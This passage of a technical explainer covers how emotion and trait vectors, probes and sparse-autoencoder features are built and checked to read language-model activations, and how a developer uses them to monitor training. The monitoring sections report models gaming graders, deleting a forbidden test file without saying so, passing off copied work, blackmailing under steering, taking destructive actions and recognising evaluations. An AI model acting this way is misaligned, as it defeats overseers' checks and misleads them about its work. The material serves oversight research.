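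The subtraction cannot remove anything that accompanies one emotion more than the others. If frightened characters usually have pounding hearts, the "afraid" vector will partly represent pounding hearts. The result also depends on which emotions are on the list. A score of zero means the average emotion on the list, not the absence of emotion, and this list has more unpleasant emotions than pleasant ones.

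Sofroniew and colleagues found that things unrelated to emotion sometimes affected the scores, so they added another step. They generated dialogues between a person and an AI assistant about matters such as programming and factual questions, with instructions to leave out all feelings and even pleasantries. They then computed the principal components of the model's activations on these dialogues, kept the leading ones until they accounted for 50% of the variance, and removed them from each vector:

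v_e ← v_e − Σₖ (v_e · pₖ) pₖ

where the pₖ are the components, each of length 1. The reasoning is that a direction along which emotionless texts differ a lot probably represents something other than emotion. For example, suppose the raw vector is (3,1) and neutral texts differ mainly along (0,1). The step changes the vector to (3,0), and the second coordinate no longer affects the score.

This step removes the leading directions entirely, whereas Fisher's discriminant only gives such directions less weight. It doesn't need each story to be paired with a neutral one, but it can discard useful signal if the model uses the same direction for emotion and for ordinary content.

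The step seems to help modestly. Sofroniew and colleagues report that it reduced fluctuations from token to token and that their qualitative findings held without it. In Hollowell's reconstruction on another model, it removed 18% of the variance in the vectors. It also raised the correlation between the vectors' main axis and human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) from 0.68 to 0.72.

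### Do the vectors read emotions in new text?

Sofroniew and colleagues first scored a large collection of documents with the vectors and found that the highest-scoring passages illustrated the corresponding emotions. They then wrote twelve user messages, each meant to suggest one emotion without naming it. In the message for "afraid", someone is breaking into the user's apartment and the user's phone is almost dead. They took the activation at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply, and computed its cosine similarity with the vectors. The messages generally scored high on the intended emotion. All twelve also scored high on "loving", which the researchers think reflects the model's tendency to respond with empathy.

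Twelve messages are enough to show that the scores are sensible, but too few to estimate how often a reading would be wrong. The researchers reported no AUROC or error rate for this test.

A second test changed only a number in the prompt. One template was "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", with values of X from safe to dangerous, and the scores changed with the dose. In a related prompt, the user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" score was higher at 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg. The difference appeared only in the later layers and was largest at the colon before the reply. These two prompts differ by one digit, so they match more closely than most contrast pairs. The user claims to feel great in both, so the vector can't be detecting only the mood the user describes.

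The third test compared the scores with the model's preferences. Sonnet chose between the two activities in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs of 64 activities, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone was rated 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people was rated 583. The researchers then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and projected the activations at the tokens that named the activity onto the vectors. The ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on "blissful" and −0.74 with scores on "hostile".

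These correlations are strong evidence that the vectors capture valence, but weaker evidence that the "blissful" vector detects bliss in particular. Many of the low-rated activities are harmful, so any vector that distinguishes pleasant from unpleasant text would probably produce a similar correlation.

To test steering, the researchers added a vector at the tokens of half the activities and recomputed the ratings. "Blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would win about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, the steering effects correlated at 0.85 with the correlations found by reading. Steering towards "desperate" also made the model more likely to use blackmail in a test scenario.

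### Whose emotion does the vector read?

A conversation can contain several emotions at once, for example when a frightened user talks to a calm assistant. To find out which one the vectors measure, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion should differ from the assistant's. The vectors' scores at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly with their scores at the colon before the reply (r = 0.11). The scores at the colon predicted the average scores over the reply's first 20 tokens better (r = 0.87) than the scores at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59).

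The choice of token therefore largely determines whose emotion one reads. The researchers conclude that the vectors measure the emotion most relevant to the text the model is about to process or write, not a lasting mood. This matters when tracking emotions over a long conversation. For example, *Reading Between The Lines* (Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to study how the demeanor of simulated witnesses changes during a legal deposition. If the vectors behave there as they do in Sonnet, each score reflects only that moment, and a low score late in the testimony would not show that the witness's earlier anger had gone.

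The separation between the two speakers may not hold in other models. An informal replication on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, mostly matched the Sonnet results. However, the scores at the assistant's position correlated at 0.63 with the user's emotion, compared with 0.11 in Sonnet. A high "afraid" score just before Llama replies is therefore more likely than in Sonnet to reflect the user's fear.

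### Stories or dialogues?

Sofroniew and colleagues also built vectors from dialogues between a human and an AI, with an emotion assigned to each speaker. This let them average over one speaker's turns and label the result with either speaker's emotion. Vectors for the current speaker's emotion were similar whether the human or the AI was speaking. Vectors for the other speaker's emotion were also similar in both cases, but they were nearly at right angles to those for the current speaker's. The same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced the speaker labels with generic names, so it doesn't depend on one of the speakers being an AI.

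The story vectors were closer to the vectors for the current speaker. On the messages with implicit emotions, the scores from these two sets of vectors had an average r² of 0.66 across emotions. That is substantial agreement, but it leaves about a third of the variation in one set of scores unexplained by the other. The comparison also doesn't show which set is more accurate, because neither was checked against correct answers.

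Another dialogue corpus produced a detector that failed outside its own data. The researchers wanted to find out whether the model represents a speaker's underlying emotion even when the speaker doesn't express it. They generated dialogues in which speakers expressed an emotion, hid it, or talked about something else, and trained a logistic regression to identify which of 15 emotions the speaker had. On held-out dialogues its accuracy was:

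| Type of dialogue | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Emotion expressed naturally | 71% |
| Emotion hidden | 76% |
| Emotion unexpressed, neutral topic | 39% |
| Emotion unexpressed, speaker writes a story | 76% |
| Emotion unexpressed, speaker discusses other people | 83% |

These results compare well with the 6.7% expected by chance. When the researchers applied the classifier to natural documents, however, even the highest-scoring passages had very low scores and little emotional content. They suspect the classifier had learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues. The training method and the target also differed from those of the story vectors, so the corpus alone may not explain the failure. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes likewise did well on held-out data from the same source as their training data and worse on role-play.

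### The same model with different stories

In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) varied which model wrote the stories. Two small open models, Apertus-8B (whose training data and code are public) and Google's Gemma-4-E4B, each wrote a corpus. The researchers built vectors for each model from both corpora.

They evaluated the vectors by their geometry, following another analysis in the original study. That analysis computes the principal components of the 171 vectors and checks whether an emotion's position along them matches human ratings. In Sonnet, the first component correlated with valence at 0.81, and the second correlated with arousal (how intense or activated an emotion is) at 0.66. "Outraged" and "enthusiastic" are high in arousal, and "nostalgic" is low. The table shows the highest correlation that van der Ben and colleagues found at any layer.

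| Model | Author of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Changing the corpus moved the valence correlation by 0.04, less than changing the model did. For arousal, the corpus mattered far more than the model. Apertus-8B had a higher arousal correlation with Gemma's stories than with its own, so the advantage of Gemma's stories can't come from models reading their own writing better. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and contain more physical signs of arousal, but didn't analyze the texts to check.

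The difference could also be due to chance. There were only nine stories per emotion, and both models were given the same ones, so an unlucky sample from Apertus would lower the arousal correlation in both. In the earlier calculation of how many examples a vector needs, a vector built from ten examples had a cosine of only 0.45 with the true vector. The amount of noise in these stories is unknown, but generating each corpus several times would show how much of the difference is due to the author.

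The vectors can also contain information about arousal even if the correlation is low, because the test used only the second component and arousal may be spread over several. In Hollowell's reconstruction, the second component alone had a correlation of 0.67 with arousal, and the best combination of the second and third had a correlation of 0.75.

The two models also differed in which layers showed valence. In Apertus-8B, the first component was almost uncorrelated with valence in the first half of the layers, and the correlation passed 0.60 about 63% of the way through. In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation peaked in the first 40% of the layers. With the Apertus stories, it fell to nearly zero by layer 18 of 42 and recovered only to about 0.2. A user who followed the two-thirds rule from the Sonnet study would choose a good layer in Apertus but could choose a poor one in Gemma. However, the vectors'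 overall arrangement stayed similar across Gemma's layers, so the valence information may still have been in a different component.

### Geometry is not detection

These correlations describe how the 171 vectors relate to each other, not how well a vector detects an emotion in new text. Some errors that would ruin a reading don't affect them. Suppose we add the same vector c to all 171 vectors. Principal component analysis normally first subtracts the average, which removes c, so its results stay the same. But when we score a text with activation h, each dot product changes by h·c, which could be much larger than the signal.

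The recipe that van der Ben and colleagues describe for the corpus experiment removes the neutral components but doesn't subtract the mean over emotions. This makes no difference to their analysis, but anyone using the vectors to read emotions would have to subtract the mean first. Otherwise, all 171 vectors would largely measure how much a text resembles a short story.

The geometry may also come partly from the words in the stories. Hollowell tested this by replacing the activations with the model's token embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that it looks up before the first layer. These don't depend on context, so their average only summarizes which words a story contains. The resulting vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.96. The first component had a correlation of 0.48 with valence, compared with 0.72 at the layer used for the main results, but for arousal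 the correlation was only 0.18, compared with 0.67. Much of the valence geometry can therefore be recovered from vocabulary alone, so finding it in a new model is only weak evidence that the model's vectors capture more than vocabulary. Sofroniew and colleagues expected something similar and treated the geometry as a sanity check.

### A full-scale reconstruction

Hollowell's study is the closest replication of the original method. It used Gemma 2 27B, a base model, which is trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. The original stories are not public, so Hollowell had Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories with the published prompt, as well as 500 neutral dialogues.

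| | Sofroniew and colleagues | Van der Ben and colleagues | Hollowell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model studied | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apertus-8B, Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma 2 27B |
| Author of the stories | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apertus-8B, Gemma-4-E4B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Stories per emotion | 1,200 | 9 | 1,200 |
| Tokens averaged | From the 50th | All | From the 50th |
| Mean over emotions subtracted | Yes | Not described | Yes |
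| Valence correlation | 0.81 | 0.72–0.83 (best layer) | 0.72 |
| Arousal correlation | 0.66 | 0.17–0.45 (best layer) | 0.67 |

Hollowell's valence correlation has a 95% confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.85, so the difference from Sonnet could be due to the small number of rated emotions (45 in both studies). Van der Ben and colleagues took their ratings from a different source, so their figures are not directly comparable.

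Although the arousal correlation almost exactly matched the original, Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated because it appeared only in the later layers and only with the full list of emotions. With random subsets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43, so the choice of emotion words is another part of the corpus that can change the result. Hollowell also used a different model and a different number of stories from the comparison of story authors, so the 0.67 correlation is not good evidence that Claude writes the best stories for capturing arousal.

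Hollowell also tested the vectors on 47,274 documents that were not used to build them. Each vector gave higher scores to the stories it was built from than to ordinary text. The median gap was 2.1 standard deviations of the ordinary-text scores, and the gaps ranged from 1.0 for the weakest vector to 3.9 for "playful". The weakest vectors were for general distress, such as "troubled" and "upset". The gaps probably overstate how well the vectors detect traits, since the vectors were built from the same stories.

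The highest-scoring passages were usually appropriate, but the highest-scoring token within them often wasn't. For 90 of the 171 vectors, the top token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". This happened even more often with random directions, about 66% of the time, so it is partly a general property of extreme scores. Some passages were also wrong, such as a patent for a combustion engine that was among the top results for both "desperate" and "surprised".

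Related vectors were also hard to tell apart by their highest-scoring passages. Hollowell took the top 20 passages for each of 16 fear-related vectors and found that the 320 results peaked at only 72 different places. Many of these places described physical symptoms, and Hollowell concludes that the fear vectors together behave like a single detector of racing hearts. One would expect this sort of error from stories that had to show fear through the body. It suggests reading the vectors over whole passages and treating closely related emotions as a group.

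An attempt to repeat the test with twelve implicit emotions failed because the intended emotion didn't have the highest score for any of the twelve messages. The vectors had very different average scores, so some scored high on almost everything. After Hollowell subtracted each vector's average over the twelve messages, the intended emotion was among the top 15 of 171 every time. Hollowell doesn't count this as a success because the correction came after the first result. The test also used the last token of the user's message, which was the less informative position in Sonnet too. Still, the failure shows why raw scores on "afraid" and "angry" shouldn't be compared without first measuring how each vector scores on a set of ordinary texts.

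### Stories or contrast pairs?

No published study seems to have built vectors for the same trait from stories and from contrast pairs and compared how well they detect it. The indirect evidence is mixed. Hollowell cites Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), who found that emotion vectors from different datasets could be swapped with little loss, and Jeong (2026), who found that differences in implementation could reduce agreement between studies to a correlation of 0.02 to 0.03.

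Stories help with traits that a model is reluctant to show. A model that refuses to be hateful towards a user may still write about a hateful character, so the data is less likely to lack examples of the trait. However, the vector then comes from a character's emotion, which is often exaggerated. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that their vectors may favor stereotyped or explicit expressions of emotion.

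They expect the method to work for many concepts other than emotions. For a trait like sycophancy, a vector built from stories about people who flatter would have to detect flattery in the model's own replies. The emotion vectors transferred from characters to the assistant in a similar way, at least in Sonnet. Contrast pairs made from the model's own replies don't need this transfer, so they may be safer for traits of the model's behavior, but nobody appears to have measured the difference.

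## What pre-made vectors exist, and how are they used to read a model?

Someone who doesn't want to generate stories or contrast pairs can look for an existing vector. Research papers, software toolkits and model-sharing sites offer them, and a sparse autoencoder provides thousands at once. People often made these vectors to steer models or to study how a model represents characters, so a downloaded vector needs testing before anyone relies on its readings.

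### Published trait sets and the Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for 240 traits in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wanted to locate the Assistant, the helpful character that a chatbot plays by default, among all the characters the model could play.

Lu and colleagues started with 275 roles, including "consultant" and "ghost". A language model wrote five system prompts for each role, and the model being studied answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A judge model sorted the replies into full, partial and no role-play. For each role, they averaged the activations over all reply tokens, separately for full and partial role-play, and kept only averages based on at least ten replies. They then reran the pipeline with 240 traits, such as "methodical" and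 "flippant", instead of roles.

A role vector made this way is an average, not a difference. Lu and colleagues subtracted the mean over all roles before analyzing the vectors. If the trait vectors were made the same way, a user has to subtract the mean over traits before reading with them, as with the emotion vectors.

The Assistant Axis, on the other hand, is a difference:

v = mean activation of the default Assistant − mean of the full role-play vectors

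For the first term, the model answered the same questions with no system prompt or with one that asked it to behave normally. A high score means the activations resemble those of the default Assistant. The first principal component of the role vectors points in a similar direction (cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer). Lu and colleagues recommend using the difference instead, because the component may capture something else in another model.

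Lu and colleagues used the axis to read simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Scores stayed near the Assistant end when the user wanted help with code or writing, and fell when the user discussed emotional problems or asked the model about its own nature. To test whether low scores predict harm, they combined role prompts and harmless questions into 2,750 opening turns and followed each with 440 harmful requests. Lower scores on the opening turn went with a higher rate of harmful replies. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52 in size, so the score accounts for 15 to 27% of the variation in that rate. This is partly because a low score doesn't identify the character that has replaced the Assistant. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, but "demon" gave more harmful replies.

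The trait vectors served mainly to interpret the axis. In Qwen, the vectors for "transparent" and "grounded" pointed towards the Assistant end, and those for "enigmatic" and "subversive" pointed away from it. These comparisons don't test how well the "subversive" vector detects subversive replies.

The paper links to code and to full transcripts of its case studies. Someone with the code but not the vector files would need to generate about 288,000 replies per model to rebuild the trait set, assuming each trait needs as many replies as a role. Rebuilding a single trait vector takes far fewer replies, but that vector would be purpose-built rather than pre-made.

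### Toolkits, shared files and SAE features

traitinterp, an open-source toolkit for making and reading trait vectors, comes with six traits already extracted, as well as the datasets to extract them again. By default it chooses the layer where steering most increases the trait without making the text incoherent. Only if there are no steering results does it choose by how well the vector separates trait from non-trait examples. A user who wants readings should reverse that order.

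Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) built EasySteer to make steering fast, and they evaluated it on steering. It includes pre-computed vectors and examples in eight areas, such as safety, truthfulness, sentiment and personality. In one demonstration from the "knowledge" area, steering makes a model answer that the capital of the UK is Paris. We have no reason to expect a projection onto such a vector to measure whether the model knows the capital. Some of EasySteer's methods learn a more complicated change to the activations than adding a vector, so they provide no single direction to project onto.

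Researchers also release individual vectors, as Aamir and Bin Adil did with their capitulation directions. A vector for Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 coordinates and takes up only 16 kilobytes at two bytes per coordinate, so anyone can easily upload one to a model hub (a site for sharing models, such as Hugging Face). A vector can be on a hub without anyone having checked what it detects.

SAE features are the largest source of pre-made vectors. The website Neuronpedia lets users search the features of many open models by label and see the texts on which each feature is most active. EasySteer can fetch features from it automatically.

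A feature has two vectors, and using the wrong one changes the reading. In a basic SAE, the activity of feature j is

aⱼ = max(0, eⱼ·h + bⱼ)

where eⱼ is the encoder vector and bⱼ an offset. The decoder vector dⱼ is what the SAE adds to its reconstruction of h when the feature is active, and it is also the usual choice for steering. Suppose e = (1,−0.5), b = −1 and d = (1,0). For the activation (1,1), the feature's activity is max(0, 1 − 0.5 − 1) = 0, but the projection onto d is 1. Someone who downloads only the decoder vector would get a positive score from an inactive feature.

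| Source | Example | What the user gets | Main gap for reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published trait set | Lu and colleagues | 240 traits and the Assistant Axis, for three models | Tests of single traits on new text |
| Toolkit | traitinterp | Six traits, and tools to make more | The default layer favors steering |
| Toolkit | EasySteer | Vectors for eight areas | The evaluation concerns steering |
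| Shared file | Aamir and Bin Adil | One behavior, capitulation | The definition may not fit the user's question |
| SAE features | Neuronpedia | Thousands of labeled features per model | The labels come after training |

### Matching the model, layer and tokens

A user who finds a sycophancy vector for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can screen a chatbot's replies with it only if the chatbot runs on the same model, because the coordinates of separately trained models don't correspond. In Qwen3-8B, the Llama vector would behave like a random direction, with a typical cosine of 1/64 with the direction the user wants. The software would still compute a score without an error, because both models have activations with 4,096 coordinates. The checkpoint matters too, though a vector often still works to some degree on another version of the same model.

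"Layer 16" is ambiguous because Hugging Face's Transformers library numbers the layers from 0, but its list of hidden states starts with the token embeddings, so the output of layer 16 is at index 17. An error of one layer will probably lower accuracy only a little, because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the error is easy to miss. A larger error can remove the signal, as van der Ben and colleagues' valence results for Gemma suggest. The user also needs to know where within the layer the vector belongs. Lu and colleagues recorded the residual stream after the MLP, whereas traitinterp can also record the separate outputs of the attention and MLP modules.

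The choice of which tokens to score determines both whose trait the vector measures and how noisy the score is. Suppose single-token scores in ordinary text have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. If the tokens were independent, the average over a 100-token reply would have a standard deviation of 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 would then flag 0.6% of reply averages but 40% of single tokens. Real tokens are correlated, so the gap is smaller in practice, but a threshold set for averages still shouldn't be used on single tokens.

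The prompt format also has to match. Sofroniew and colleagues took their readings at the colon after "Assistant". Llama's chat format has no such colon, so a user has to find the equivalent token, the last one before the reply, and check that the vector works there.

### Sign and scale

Reversing a vector's sign turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1. A few labeled examples will reveal the mistake, but documentation can be confusing about direction. For example, the Assistant Axis is defined so that the default Assistant's average reply scores higher than the average of the full role-play vectors. Most of the projections in Lu and colleagues' data come from role prompts, so one would expect the default Assistant's average to fall at a high percentile, but they report that it falls near the 25th. They may have counted from the other end, so anyone who wants to use the 25th percentile as a threshold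 should first check where default replies fall.

Scale errors are just as easy to make. In the two-dimensional worked example, the trait vector was (3,0), the threshold was 2.5, and the scores were projections, which divide by the vector's length. If a user forgets to divide, all five scores triple, and the two non-trait texts exceed the threshold because they score 3 instead of 1. The ranking doesn't change, so AUROC stays the same and can't be used to detect the error. traitinterp offers raw, normalized and cosine scores, and a published threshold works only with the kind of score it was chosen for.

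### Setting a baseline and a threshold

Raw scores need to be compared with a baseline, as Hollowell's failed test on implicit emotions showed. Suppose ordinary replies average 12 on an "afraid" vector, with a standard deviation of 2, and 5 on an "angry" vector, with a standard deviation of 1. A new reply scores 14 on "afraid" and 8 on "angry". Subtracting each vector's average and dividing by its standard deviation gives 1 for "afraid" and 3 for "angry", so the "angry" score is much more unusual, even though the raw "afraid" score is higher.

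The baseline texts should match the format, length and subject of the texts the user wants to score, but lack the trait. If the baseline consists of encyclopedia articles and the user is scoring a chatbot's replies to customers, the scores will partly measure the difference between articles and chat.

With enough baseline texts, the user can choose a threshold by its false-alarm rate. A threshold at the 99th percentile of the baseline flags 1% of ordinary replies, which may be too many if the trait is rare. If 1 in 1,000 replies is sycophantic and the vector detects 80% of those, the user gets 80 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones in 100,000 replies. This is acceptable if a person or another model reviews the flagged replies, but not if a flag automatically blocks the reply.

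### Testing on labeled examples

The last step is to score some examples whose labels the user trusts. With 20 sycophantic and 20 candid replies, a measured AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.66 to 0.94. That is precise enough to detect a reversed sign (AUROC of about 0.2) or the wrong model (about 0.5), but not to choose between two decent vectors. With 100 replies of each kind, the interval narrows to about 0.74 to 0.86.

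A user with enough labeled examples to check a pre-made vector also has enough to build their own. The user could fit a vector to half the examples and compare it with the pre-made one on the other half. A pre-made vector saves the most work when labeled examples are scarce, which is also when it is hardest to check.

### What a published vector should come with

traitinterp stores each vector in a folder structure whose names record the trait, the model variant, the token position, the part of the layer, the extraction method and the layer number. The exact model is in a separate configuration file. This covers most of what a user has to match, provided the vector stays in its folder. Someone who copies only the file to a model hub loses nearly all of it.

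Anyone who publishes a vector should also give its sign, its length and any mean or components they removed. They should include the contrast prompts or stories, because two vectors with the same trait name can detect very different things. They should also report baseline scores on a described set of ordinary texts and an AUROC on examples that weren't used to make the vector or choose its layer. If they include a few example texts with the correct scores, users can check that their software reproduces those scores, which would catch most errors of layer, token and scale.

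### How Anthropic selects SAE features for monitoring

A developer can combine ready-made and purpose-built vectors to read its own model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes several such readings.

To look for misbehavior during training, Anthropic watched features from a general-purpose SAE that it had trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. It found some of these features using contrast pairs, which an automated pipeline generated for a list of concepts, including reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), deception and distress. The researchers added others they had noticed while studying individual transcripts.

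They periodically sampled transcripts from training and, for each feature, flagged those in which its highest activity exceeded the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction. People reviewed the most concerning groups.

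The later steps are necessary because the first one produces many false alarms. If Anthropic had watched 50 independent features, each flagging 1% of ordinary transcripts, 39% of ordinary transcripts would have had at least one flag. Taking the maximum over tokens also makes long transcripts more likely to be flagged. If a feature exceeds some level on 0.1% of tokens, a 100-token transcript has about a 10% chance of containing such a token, and a 1,000-token transcript has a 63% chance. The calibration transcripts therefore have to be about as long as the monitored ones.

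This procedure finds episodes worth reading but doesn't measure how common a behavior is. In one episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for grading criteria, which it eventually found. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so the model emptied them instead, and a feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. The label describes the texts on which the feature is usually active, and doesn't establish that the model felt guilt.

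An SAE may also lack the feature needed to answer a question. The model once deleted a test file it was not allowed to modify and didn't mention this in its report. Another tool, the activation verbalizer, detected signs of reasoning about a grader on about 10% of the tokens, but no SAE feature indicated this. Anthropic suspects its dictionary may have been too small to contain such a feature.

### What Anthropic read with emotion and persona vectors

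The emotion vectors came from stories, as in the Sonnet study, and Anthropic reused them in several analyses, including one of how the model represents its own situation. The researchers asked the model 450 questions on subjects such as shutdown, memory and its lack of legal rights, and scored the emotion vectors at the token before each reply. They subtracted the scores on simple factual questions as a baseline. They grouped the emotions into six clusters, such as sadness and joy, and compared the scores with those on messages from mildly distressed users.

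The sadness reading was clearly higher for the distressed users than for the questions about the model's situation. In most earlier models, the two readings were similar. Rewording 90 of the questions to sound positive lowered the sadness reading only slightly, from 0.014 to 0.007.

The researchers also had a judge model rate the emotions expressed in the replies, and its ratings correlated with the vectors' scores at 0.46 for valence, 0.45 for depression and only 0.18 for calm. Some of the disagreement came from replies that described an emotion without expressing it. In one, the model wrote about "something that functions like resistance". The judge scored the expressed emotion at 1.2 out of 10, while the depression vector's score was two standard deviations above its mean. Anthropic cautions that the vectors' scores are not evidence about subjective experience.

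Anthropic also combined emotion vectors with persona vectors to study destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. It compared the turns before such actions with turns from similar transcripts in which the model stopped to think. On average, positive emotions scored higher before the destructive actions, while negative emotions and personas such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" scored lower. A high anger score would therefore have been the wrong warning sign. These are group averages, so they don't establish how well the vectors could predict a single action.

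### How often did Mythos Preview treat an audit as a test?

If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, the test doesn't reliably show how it will behave in use. Anthropic therefore looked for signs of evaluation awareness, meaning that the model represents its situation as an evaluation, whether or not it says so.

For this one question, the researchers built a vector by difference of means, contrasting prompts that described a situation as a test with prompts that described the same situation without that framing. They found the vector "somewhat noisy" and only weakly correlated with their other measure, which used an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe an activation in words. They applied the verbalizer to the activation at the colon after "Assistant" and had a grader look for references to evaluation in the descriptions.

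The published rates of evaluation awareness come from the verbalizer and from grading the model's text. None of them comes from the contrast vector or SAE features. They also differ in what they count:

| What was counted | Share | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in simulated audits | 7.6% | Evaluation awareness, mostly unmentioned |
| Turns in simulated audits | 9.4% | Ambiguous signs |
| Separate conversations within audits | 28.7% | Some unmentioned awareness |
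| Whole audits | More than half | Some awareness in the activations |
| Turns in Anthropic's own use of Claude Code | About 0.3% | Awareness in the activations |

For the third figure, Anthropic reports that 71.3% of conversations had no unmentioned awareness, which leaves 28.7% that did. The "about 29% of transcripts" in its summary is probably the same result, since the rate for whole audits is over half. That rate may be higher partly because some audits end with an open discussion of the evaluation.

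The share rises with the size of the unit because a longer text has more chances to contain at least one sign. If every turn independently had a 7.6% chance of containing a sign, a four-turn conversation would have a 27% chance of containing at least one. No single one of these figures is therefore the rate of evaluation awareness, and models can be compared only with the same unit and the same tool.

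In the last row, a control from 465 transcripts of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, seven of about 2,700 turns showed signs of awareness. The low rate suggests that the verbalizer doesn't report such signs everywhere. But the audits involved situations much more dramatic than ordinary coding, and Anthropic notes that false signs might be more common in real high-stakes use. The verbalizer can also invent details, and there were no correct answers to check its output against.

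The contrast vector still helped select examples. The researchers published four cases that the verbalizer identified and that also scored in the top 5% on the vector. In one, the model declined to help buy enriched uranium and discussed only the real dangers, while the verbalizer's output described a safety evaluation. Agreement between two imperfect tools makes an individual case more credible but doesn't validate the overall rates.

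### From sampled transcripts to every transcript

Anthropic kept the SAE procedure for Claude Opus 4.7, but by June 2026 it had replaced the features used for the first screening, which were selected from a general dictionary, with probes trained for each concern. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, the company trained probes for dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions and evaluation awareness. It ran them on every transcript during most of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A Claude-based investigator then examined the concerning transcripts, mainly with a newer verbalizer.

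The probes sometimes flagged problems that had little to do with their names. A "feeling bored" probe flagged a transcript in which the model copied from a reference solution found in the project's history, then presented the work as its own. The flag was useful for screening, but it would be a mistake to count it as a case of boredom.

For both models, Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring exposed, but it never used the scores directly as a training signal. Rewarding a model for low scores on a deception probe could teach it to deceive in ways the probe doesn't detect. Fixing the problems that a probe finds also pushes the model somewhat toward undetected deception, though much less directly.

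## Do ready-made sparse autoencoder features detect traits as well as vectors fitted to data?

Anthropic's switch from SAE features to purpose-trained probes is consistent with experiments on concepts in text, where vectors fitted to labeled examples worked better. An SAE feature chosen by its label detects a concept much worse than a difference of means does, but a feature chosen with labeled examples does almost as well. It is less clear whether this holds for traits of the model itself.

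### How an SAE learns its features

An SAE takes in an activation and tries to output the same activation, using only a few entries from a large dictionary. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, give the general form. With h for the activation, it is

a = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Da + b′ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b′

The rows of E are the encoder vectors eⱼ and the columns of D are the decoder vectors dⱼ, so the first line extends the earlier formula for one feature's activity to all features. In some versions, σ sets small positive values to zero as well as negative ones. The second line gives the reconstruction, ĥ. An SAE has more features than the activation has coordinates. For example, activations in Gemma 2-9B have 3,584 coordinates, and the SAEs Google released for it have between about 16,000 and a million features.

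Training adjusts E, D and the two offsets to minimize the average, over many activations, of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the activities, which discourages using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The decoder vectors usually have length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the activities tiny and the decoder vectors long. Another common design, the TopK SAE, drops the second term and keeps only the k largest activities.

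Gadgil and colleagues trained their SAEs on 800 million tokens of ordinary text. An SAE is trained without concept labels, so it learns a feature only if that feature helps to reconstruct many activations. A trait that is rare in the training text has little effect on the average reconstruction error and may not get a feature. In *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), "feature" means a concept the model uses, and "latent" means a direction the SAE has learned, which may or may not match a feature.

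The penalty also sets weak activities to zero. For a single feature present with strength s, the activity a that minimizes (s − a)² + λa is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 2, strengths of 5, 1.5 and 0.8 become activities of 4, 0.5 and 0, so a weak trait can score the same as an absent one. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025), which tested SAE features as concept detectors on images and text, suggests that this suppression may blur the contrast between the strongest activations and moderate ones. TopK SAEs avoid the shrinkage but still set weak activities to zero.

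### Why the encoder detects and the decoder steers

The encoder has to estimate how much of a feature's decoder vector is present in an activation that also contains other features. If the decoder vectors overlap, projecting the activation onto them doesn't give the right amounts.

Suppose feature 1 has the decoder vector d₁ = (1,0) and feature 2 has d₂ = (0.6,0.8). The encoder vector e₁ = (1,−0.75) is at right angles to d₂, so it ignores feature 2:

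| Activation | What it contains | Projection onto d₁ | e₁·h |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,0) | 2 units of feature 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (3,4) | 5 units of feature 2 | 3 | 0 |
| (5,4) | Both | 5 | 2 |

Reading with the decoder vector would give the second activation a higher score than the first, although the second contains none of feature 1. The decoder vector is better for steering, because adding d₁ adds one unit of feature 1 and nothing else, whereas adding e₁ would also remove 0.94 units of feature 2. This resembles the earlier comparison, in which Fisher's discriminant was better for reading and the difference of means was better for steering.

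A real SAE has too many features for any encoder vector to be at right angles to all the other decoder vectors. The offset b keeps a feature inactive until eⱼ·h exceeds a threshold, so small overlaps don't activate it.

### How features get their labels

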